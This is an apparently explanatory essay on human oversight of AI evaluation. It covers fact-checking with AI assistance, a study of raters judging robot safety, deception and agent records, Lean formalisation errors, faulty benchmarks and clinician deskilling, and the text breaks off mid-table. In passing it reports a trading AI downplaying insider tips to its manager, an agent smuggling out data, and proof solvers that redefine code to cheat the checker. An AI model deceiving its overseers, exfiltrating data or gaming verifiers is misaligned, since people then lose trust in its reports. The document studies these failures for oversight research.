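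Such judgments carry less information than correct answers, so the organiser needs more of them. Matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A judgments, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 judgments for a model that is 70% accurate on four options, and 71 for one that is 20% accurate on 16 options. In their tests, Yin and colleagues got the best results by combining many such judgments with a few correct answers.

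The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. Suppose the model is 70% accurate, and all its mistakes fall on one tempting wrong option. If specialists could choose which option to rule out and always chose the most absurd one, the model would never pick it, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%. If they always ruled out the tempting one, the model would pick it 30% of the time, and the formula would give 10%.

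Specialists also have to be reliable in their own fields. If each specialist wrongly ruled out their own option in 5% of the cases where it was correct, the estimate for the same model would fall from 70% to about 67%, assuming the model's errors are spread evenly. The formula multiplies such mistakes by K − 1, so they matter more when there are many options. Yin and colleagues mention biased specialists, uncertain answers and overlapping fields as problems for future work. They tested the method with rulings generated from the answer keys of existing benchmarks, not with real specialists.

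The specialist needs little more than narrow subject knowledge and a sense of where their own field ends. They don't have to follow the model's argument or even see its answer, so the answer can't sway their judgment as it did in the research study. The method estimates how often a model is right across many questions. It can show that a particular answer is wrong only if the model picked the option that the specialist ruled out. It also requires a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could fit this form, such as tracing a software fault by asking the engineers responsible for each component whether the fault is in theirs.

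## Raters who check facts and safety cases with an AI assistant

Evaluators can divide questions among specialists, or they can let an AI judge the items it is probably right about and send the rest to people. A team at Google DeepMind tested the second approach on fact-checking, and also varied the help that people got with their share. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who summarized the team's work, call the division of items "hybridization" and the help "rater assistance". They expect human input to stay necessary as AI raters improve.

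### Sending people the items the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues asked raters to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had written to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each, quoted the most relevant passages, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called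 a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 unaided raters, who came from the online recruitment platform Prolific and could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who judged each sentence raised the human score to 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same raters, which is still below the AI.)

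People did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. When people decided those 280 and the AI decided the other 1,638, the combined accuracy was 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that went to people, multiplied by their advantage on them:

280 / 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

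In a later round, raters also saw the evidence the AI had found. Their majority vote reached 84.5% accuracy on the same 280 sentences, which brought combined accuracy to 91.3%.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the highest score on these same sentences, and they didn't test it on new ones. The gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, although many other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

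A bigger limitation is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. The percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people, which left about 125 unexamined. After the evidence-assisted raters finished, roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no rater had looked at. The confidence score measures how often the AI's runs agree with each other, so an error it makes every time gets the highest score.

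### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 raters each to find out which kind of help worked best. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table covers five of the groups and the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
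|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no reliable change | no reliable change |

The last column is the catch rate, and the accuracy formula from the GPT-3.5 chat study applies here too:

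accuracy = share the AI gets right × human accuracy there + share it gets wrong × catch rate

For the unaided group, this gives 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5%, or about 67.4%, which matches the measured score to within rounding. The 45% in the fourth row is the catch rate that fits the other figures in that row.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict caused over-reliance. Raters became about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and confidence score without reasoning also reliably reduced how often they caught the AI's errors. A verdict alone seemed to reduce this too, but the drop could have been due to chance.

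Only the quotations both helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The rise in the catch rate from 61.5% to 64.0% could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes found useful pages and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Their sample output shows how a rater can benefit from seeing only quotations from the pages. It checks a sentence about whether strawberries supply a significant part of people's daily vitamin C needs. One quotation says an adult needs 40 milligrams a day, and another says 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare the figures, but could accept the AI's reasoning without checking if it were shown too.

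As in the story debates, a program checked that the quotations were genuine, but here the rater had no opposing debater to point out what the AI had left out. Raters who saw only the search results took the longest and did no better than unaided raters. The study did not test an assistant that chose quotations to mislead.

Overall accuracy can make AI help that steers raters toward an answer look better than it is. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were out, Bridgers (2024) described an experimenter who sees that assistance has raised the average score, then splits the data by whether the model was right and finds that raters do worse than they would alone when it is wrong.

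The AI was right about 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences. If reasoning and verdicts changed raters' accuracy by the same amounts on all of them as on the 280 hard ones, the overall gain under the formula would be 0.877 × 14.7 − 0.123 × 16.5, or about 11 points. On the hard sentences, the same help raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. The more accurate the assistant, the more its help raises average accuracy, even if raters catch far fewer of its mistakes.

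Neither warnings nor bonuses solved the problem. The instructions told raters that the assistant made mistakes and that they should use its information only as far as it seemed valid, and the display repeated that it could be misleading. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely statistically significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

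Contrasting arguments had helped judges in some of the story debates but did not help here. Raters who saw two opposing outputs did not over-rely on the AI, but they also gained nothing when it was right. The display was twice as long as any other, so raters may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides.

### The help that practised raters no longer needed

Jain and colleagues ran another wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, who by then had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking. Unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3% in the experiment that compared forms of help.

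The quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdicts and the confidence score, were right on only 70.0% of the hard sentences, which was reliably worse than working unaided. Without the confidence score, the same output did not reliably lower accuracy.

| Who decided the 280 hard sentences | Combined accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
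| Practised raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with the full output and confidence score | 88.9% |

These results make the earlier 91.3% harder to interpret. The researchers had opened that round to all previous participants, so some of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice. The practised raters reached 90.3% without help.

The raters may have learned to find good sources themselves. If the quotations had helped beginners mostly by sparing them a difficult search, people who could do the search themselves would have little use for them. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but they do show that assistance that helps beginners can be useless or harmful to the same pool of people later. A developer who tests an assistant once therefore won't know how long the result holds.

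### Safety judgments with two kinds of assistant

Rishub Jain, a lead author of the fact-checking study, later led a larger study on tasks closer to safety review. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,957 items from eight datasets. In one, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a plan. In another, they judged whether an AI's last message was deceptive. A third contained records of AI agents that might have been pursuing a hidden harmful goal. The other five covered factual questions, cultural knowledge, reasoning puzzles, fairness, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, since people can add little where the AI is almost always right.

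The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments, three for each item in each of three conditions. In the first condition, they worked unaided. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage raters from just accepting the model's top answer. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered those for which its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

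The three raters' most common answer counted as the human answer. The researchers compared it with what each model answered when it worked alone.

| | Human accuracy when the model was right | Catch rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
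| With Gemini's smaller questions | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Shi and colleagues report the catch rates, the overall accuracy, and how much accuracy rose on the items the models got right. The percentages in the first column follow from those figures. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, so the formula gives this for raters who saw its candidate answers:

0.653 × 83.6% + 0.347 × 20.6% ≈ 61.7%

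In every thousand items, unaided raters corrected about 127 of Sonnet's errors, while raters who saw its candidate answers corrected about 71. The aided raters made up for most of this loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right, so accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the assistant had hardly affected the raters' judgment.

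The lost corrections matter because they are what people can add to an AI rater. If someone could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters, the combination would be right 78.0% of the time. With assisted raters instead, it would be right only about 72.5% of the time.

When detailed plans for the household robot were unsafe, unaided raters judged them correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given smaller questions. Both assisted groups became more accurate on safe plans. Getting better at approving safe plans but worse at stopping unsafe ones could be a bad trade for a safety reviewer, even if average accuracy rose.

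### How the help moved the raters

Raters often failed to choose the correct answer even when it was on the screen. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% of the time on the reply-preference dataset. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its written reasons may have persuaded them, or the wrong answer may have seemed plausible to them too.

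In one deception item, a trading AI bought shares after repeated insider tips and then reported to its manager. The report mentioned the tips but played down their part in the decision. The dataset labels it "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's candidate answers included both labels, with an argument that the report obscured the real reason for the trade. All three assisted raters called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters. The label is debatable, since the report does try to make the tips sound unimportant.

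Smaller questions caused a different problem. One item asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. Gemini suggested names for some of the people in the chain. The three raters each built on a different suggestion, and each named a different wrong director. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the display didn't include it. Another item asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's ready-made answers all favoured the wrong reply, and all three raters followed them, whereas the unaided raters had chosen the right one.

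Raters who work through a model's questions may not think of the question it left out. Shi and colleagues report in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that an earlier version of the method failed on deception because the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. For the new study, the researchers made the model explain how each question related to the overall task. On the cultural questions, though, the model filled in 96% of the answers, so most raters were reviewing its work more than contributing their own.

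Checking items by hand also turned up problems with the answer key. In one agent record, raters seemed to have relied too much on the model's verdict of "suspicious". When the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had smuggled out data, as the model had described. The label apparently recorded whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded, rather than whether it had acted suspiciously. Evaluators, and researchers who score them, can apply the wrong task specification without noticing.

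### How far the second study can be trusted

The comparison between assisted and unaided raters is observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records don't show random assignment to conditions. No one worked on the same dataset in two conditions, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the robot plans, only 11 people made all the unaided judgments, compared with 21 for the candidate answers and 43 for the smaller questions. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

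The benchmark models could search the web for the factual and cultural questions, but the assistants could not. Accuracy on the factual dataset fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers, perhaps partly because the assistant had less information than the benchmark model. Without that dataset, the candidate answers would have raised overall accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it slightly.

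The difference in search also affects the catch rate, because an item counts as an AI error when the benchmark model got it wrong, and raters may have seen different advice. The fall in corrections doesn't seem to come from one dataset, however. When the researchers weighted every dataset equally and scored raters individually, accuracy on the models' errors was still 12.6 points lower with the candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with the smaller questions.

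We can be less confident in small differences in the overall scores than in the fall in the catch rate. The program that processed the raters' answers initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because of their format, but only 0.08% of the answers from raters given smaller questions. Until the researchers corrected this problem, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the smaller questions on that dataset.

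### Why confidence was a poor guide on the safety tasks

Shi and colleagues also tested routing each item to either a person or a model, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

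The contrast with the fact-checking study is smaller than it appears. When the researchers pooled all their test items, a simple rule that picked whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unaided raters, added 0.9 points to Sonnet's accuracy, compared with the 1.6 points added by Google DeepMind's routing to unaided raters. The 0.9-point gain is disappointing because perfect choices between Sonnet and the raters would have added about 12 points.

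Routing rules, which decide whether the AI or a human answers each question, missed the most human corrections on the datasets most relevant to safety. One rule relied on how consistently a model repeated its answer, and two versions of another had a different AI read the question and choose who should answer. All three missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections on the robot, deception and agent datasets, but jointly missed only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so the consistency rule kept that answer even though the unaided raters were right.

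People were still useful as raters despite their low overall accuracy. Unaided raters corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. The two models tended to fail on the same items, while people failed on different ones. On robot tasks with specific instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted.

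Shi and colleagues suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study, and asking them for their own judgment before they see any advice. They have not yet tested either change. They want tests to include items on which the model is confidently wrong, because routing by confidence would keep those items away from people.

### The same pattern in other fields

Both studies fit a pattern found in experiments on medical diagnosis, image classification and many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI.

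To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. People with an AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for two tasks:

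| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

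This helps explain why routing worked for fact-checking. Across all 1,918 sentences, raters with AI help did better than unaided raters but never beat the AI, which is consistent with the 2024 analysis. On the 280 sentences where people had the advantage, combining human and AI judgments could help. But the AI's verdicts still misled raters on those sentences, even though the raters were better than the AI on average, so skill at the task is probably not enough to make a person trust an assistant the right amount.

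The 2024 analysis found no reliable overall effect from showing an AI's explanations or confidence. Such averages can hide trade-offs like the one in the fact-checking study, where showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped and harmed by similar amounts. The experiments also varied widely, and most of their AI systems were simpler than current language models.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI explained itself. Relative to the stronger of the two alone, the combination did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. These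 are associations between studies that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test them.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different model family checked more. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families can make similar mistakes. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI working alone. The other results can show whether people did better with an assistant than without one, but not whether they and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone.

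## Machine-checked proofs and the question that was actually asked

In the studies so far, people had to decide whether an answer was right. In formal mathematics, a program can decide that, and people mainly have to make sure it is checking the right question.

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few axioms. All the cases below use Lean, a proof assistant that lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a check must also confirm that no "sorry" remains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, hosted by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. A solution to one of them counts as correct only if the kernel accepts it without "sorry" and with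 no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Mathematicians want this kind of check because AI-written proofs in ordinary language are hard to judge. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt complains that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. AI reviewers miss such mistakes too. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several independent AI reviews passed a proof with gaps. The author then asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write the proof in Lean, which exposed the gaps within about a day. The model repaired them and kept working for another week.

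Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a geometry problem, which took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean. Nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem follows, but someone must still read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

Lean also doesn't check the explanation that people read. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, turned it into Lean. The researchers were confused when they noticed, after the formal proof was finished, that one step of the draft was wrong. They translated the Lean back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

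### An easier problem than the one in the paper

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Some of them are ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) credits Bloom with working out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the formal statement of Problem 124, and it produced a complete Lean proof within hours.

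The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Choose several bases, each at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List all their powers in increasing order, starting with the zeroth power of each base, which is 1:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, …

The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once.

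A known result called Brown's criterion settles it. If a list starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To see that the powers meet this condition, let x be the next entry at any point. For each base d, let D be the lowest power of d that the list has not yet reached. The powers of d already listed add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1). Since x is the smallest power still to come, D is at least x, so

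sum of earlier entries ≥ (x − 1) × (sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1)) ≥ x − 1

and x exceeds that sum by at most 1.

Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a Lean discussion forum about the proof and asked whether it was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems first needed to confirm the statement. Bloom then wrote that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper, and the AI's solution did not appear to address it.

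In the harder version, the bases have no common factor and the list leaves out the lowest powers. Without the three 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3, so Brown's criterion no longer applies, and numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 6 can't be made. Proving that such gaps eventually stop takes a different argument. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed how easy this made the problem until Alexeev ran the tool.

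The formal statement had a separate fault. According to *Formal Conjectures*, an unintended extra hypothesis made it weaker than the question on Bloom's website. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the hypothesis, but Lean would have accepted the proof even if it had.

Anyone who could read Lean could have found the extra hypothesis by comparing the code with the website. Recognising the easier version required knowing both the 1996 paper and the 1997 collections. Neither discovery depended on following the proof. Bloom could not say which version Erdős intended in 1997. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder one and written it down wrongly, though he also saw weak evidence that Erdős and his colleagues had overlooked the easy argument.

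A similar doubt arose in January 2026, when Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's proof of Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording was vague, so it was unclear whether the proof resolved the intended version. Mathematicians later considered the problem fully resolved.

### How formal statements go wrong

Small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematical language can change a question completely. One definition in Google DeepMind's collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. For 3x² + 5x + 1, Lean gives the coefficient of x³ and of every higher power as zero, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true because no such polynomials existed under it. The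 corrected definition applies the requirement only to powers up to the polynomial's degree.

Even the answer to a question can depend on how the question is read. A solver given "1 / 2 × 2 = ?" could correctly answer 1 in Lean by treating the numbers as fractions, or 0 by treating them as natural numbers, because Lean then rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. The collection's organisers now fix the type of number before the solver sees the question.

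By the time of the 2026 paper, contributors had fixed 291 such statements.

| Source of the error | Statements fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The original text was clear, and the Lean version didn't match it | 252 (87%) | The definition of odd coefficients |
| The original text left out something that specialists assume | 23 (8%) | A question for "all N" that was meant only for large N |
| The original text was not what its author meant | 16 (5%) | Problem 918, whose wording changed as people repeated it |

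A careful reader can catch most of these errors with only the original text and a good knowledge of Lean. Catching those in the other two rows requires familiarity with the field or the history of the problem. These are only the errors somebody has found, though, and the last sort is probably the easiest to overlook, because the Lean code and the text agree.

People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Even so, a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Three were weaker than they should have been and four were impossible to prove. The remaining seven were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.

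Google DeepMind also runs AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, on the collection, and people inspect whatever it proves or disproves. Most of the results expose a badly formalised statement. This method works well when an error makes a statement easy to prove or disprove, as the empty definition of odd coefficients would. It misses a statement that is wrong but just as difficult as the right one, like half of the 14 in the audit.

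### Who wrote the statement that OpenAI proved

A company that announces an AI proof can choose the formal statement as well as the proof, and a slightly different statement may be much easier to prove. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For the Lean version, it took the statement from Google DeepMind's collection and changed only technical details such as notation, so people outside OpenAI had written the statement that Lean checked the proof against.

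The proof shows that a flow driven by an external force can break down in finite time. Proving any one of four statements settles the official Clay Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the proof establishes two of them. It leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force. A reader interested in that case would have to notice the word "forced" to see that the proof does not cover it.

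Two correct formal versions of one result can also differ in strength. The 18-page solution mentioned above concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that there is a constant C for which the number never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n). A proof listed on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, shows that this fails for every C. According to its description, another formal version is stronger and requires the number of pairs to reach n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Since C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, n^(1 + δ) eventually exceeds Erdős's bound for any C. Both versions refute the conjecture, so someone who knows only that Lean accepted "the disproof" can't tell which version it checked.

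OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, says a model generated the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors.

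For those results, specialists have to check the arguments themselves. For the formalised ones, they have to check that each Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim. This is far less work per paper, but it still requires someone who knows the subject and can read Lean. If the statements were as unreliable as those in Google DeepMind's audit, about one in seven would not match the claim. The true rate is probably lower, because it is harder to state a problem correctly in Lean without also proving it.

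### When the answer key is wrong

Software benchmarks also automate the checking. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real project and a description of a problem with it, then runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI created the Verified version to remove tasks that were impossible to solve. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

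OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was invalid.

The models contributed to this audit mainly by failing tests, which showed OpenAI where to look. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass them.

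OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, this second audit began with an automated screen, then AI agents examined tasks, and people made the final decision. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that human reviewers found tests that covered too little of the task in 9.4% of cases, while AI agents found them in 4.1%.

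To spot such a test, a reviewer has to think of a missing check, much as an evaluator has to think of a flaw that a critic left out. The comparison suggests that people were better at this, but the audit had no answer key, so some of the extra finds may have been mistaken. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider audited the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the original developers had chosen, which no one could work out from the description.

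FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, tells more in favour of AI. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, and people went through them before it released a corrected version in June. The counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* give the result:

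| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Of the 350 problems, 147 (42%) had errors. Correcting them raised all the models' scores and left their ranking similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The human reviewers may have missed so much because a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and a reviewer who follows the given solution is likely to repeat its mistakes. A strong model can solve each problem afresh and report where its answer differs from the key, and a mathematician can then find the mistake in one of the two solutions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* also counts fatally ambiguous wording as an error, alongside wrong answers and faulty checking scripts. When the wording allows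 both answers, finding a mistake can't settle the disagreement, and somebody has to decide which question the benchmark should ask.

### How much of the specification AI can take over

It is too simple to say that understanding the task specification is the hardest skill to delegate. These cases seem to support that view, since Lean can check an entire proof but has no access to what the mathematician meant. But in the FrontierMath audit, AI-assisted review found several times as many faults in the questions and answers as the experts' spot checks had suggested.

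Researchers already use AI to compare formal statements with their sources. Google DeepMind's team does this with its Gemini models and passes possible discrepancies to people. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) prompts an AI judge to look for one type of error at a time, including problems that are ambiguous or false as originally stated, and to request human review when it isn't confident. Such a judge could in principle catch most of the errors in the collection, because 87% of those fixed so far were formal statements that didn't match a clear source text.

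Where the text is unclear, an AI could ask what the person meant. In the file-access task, it might ask whether a link that an administrator placed in "/safedir" should work. This helps a person who hadn't noticed the ambiguity, and answering a question is much easier than thinking of it. But the person still needs to know what they want and see why the answer matters. For Problem 124, a good question would be whether the zeroth powers count. Someone who didn't know the 1996 paper might say yes, since the detail seems harmless, and receive a correct proof of the easy version.

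The AI also has to notice that the problem needs clarifying. The system that solves the problem may not be the best one to rely on for this, since it is more likely to solve the easier reading. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reproduces an account of Erdős Problem 367 in which Alexeev let Aristotle help with the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". *Formal Conjectures* warns of solvers that redefine parts of the surrounding code so that the kernel accepts a proof of something else. Lean's developers built a checker called Comparator to withstand submissions designed to cheat, but it can only compare a proof with the statement it is given.

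Epoch's staff can't fully check the problem statements in their newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. It contains 68 open problems that Bloom selected. Google DeepMind's collection already had 50 of them in Lean, and Epoch had AI formalise the other 18. Epoch's staff found no errors in a first review, but they say they are not Lean experts and are looking for people who are. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra proved one problem and disproved another with a counterexample. A quick counterexample can come from a real discovery or from a mistake in the statement, so a mathematician has to read the statement before accepting the result as a discovery.

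Sometimes the person who posed a question had no complete version of it in mind. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalise it showed that the question needed several more conditions. One excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of the same prime, since the answer for them is plainly no. Erdős had not written this condition down, and mathematicians had to decide that he would have agreed to it.

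## Keeping a skill that automation makes idle

Thomas Bloom recognised the easy version of Problem 124 because he knew Erdős's obscure papers. Evaluators pick up that kind of knowledge by doing the work, and they do less of it when an assistant takes over the routine part. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps people able to handle abnormal cases, but still leaves those cases to them. So even an organisation that knew exactly which skills its evaluators needed would still have to maintain those skills.

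Raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study got better at working unaided as they practised. Whether people get worse when practice stops is harder to study, because researchers must follow professionals for months and then take the assistant away. The most direct evidence so far comes from doctors who examine the bowel.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

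Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. After that, the system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared about three months before the introduction with three months after.

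| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
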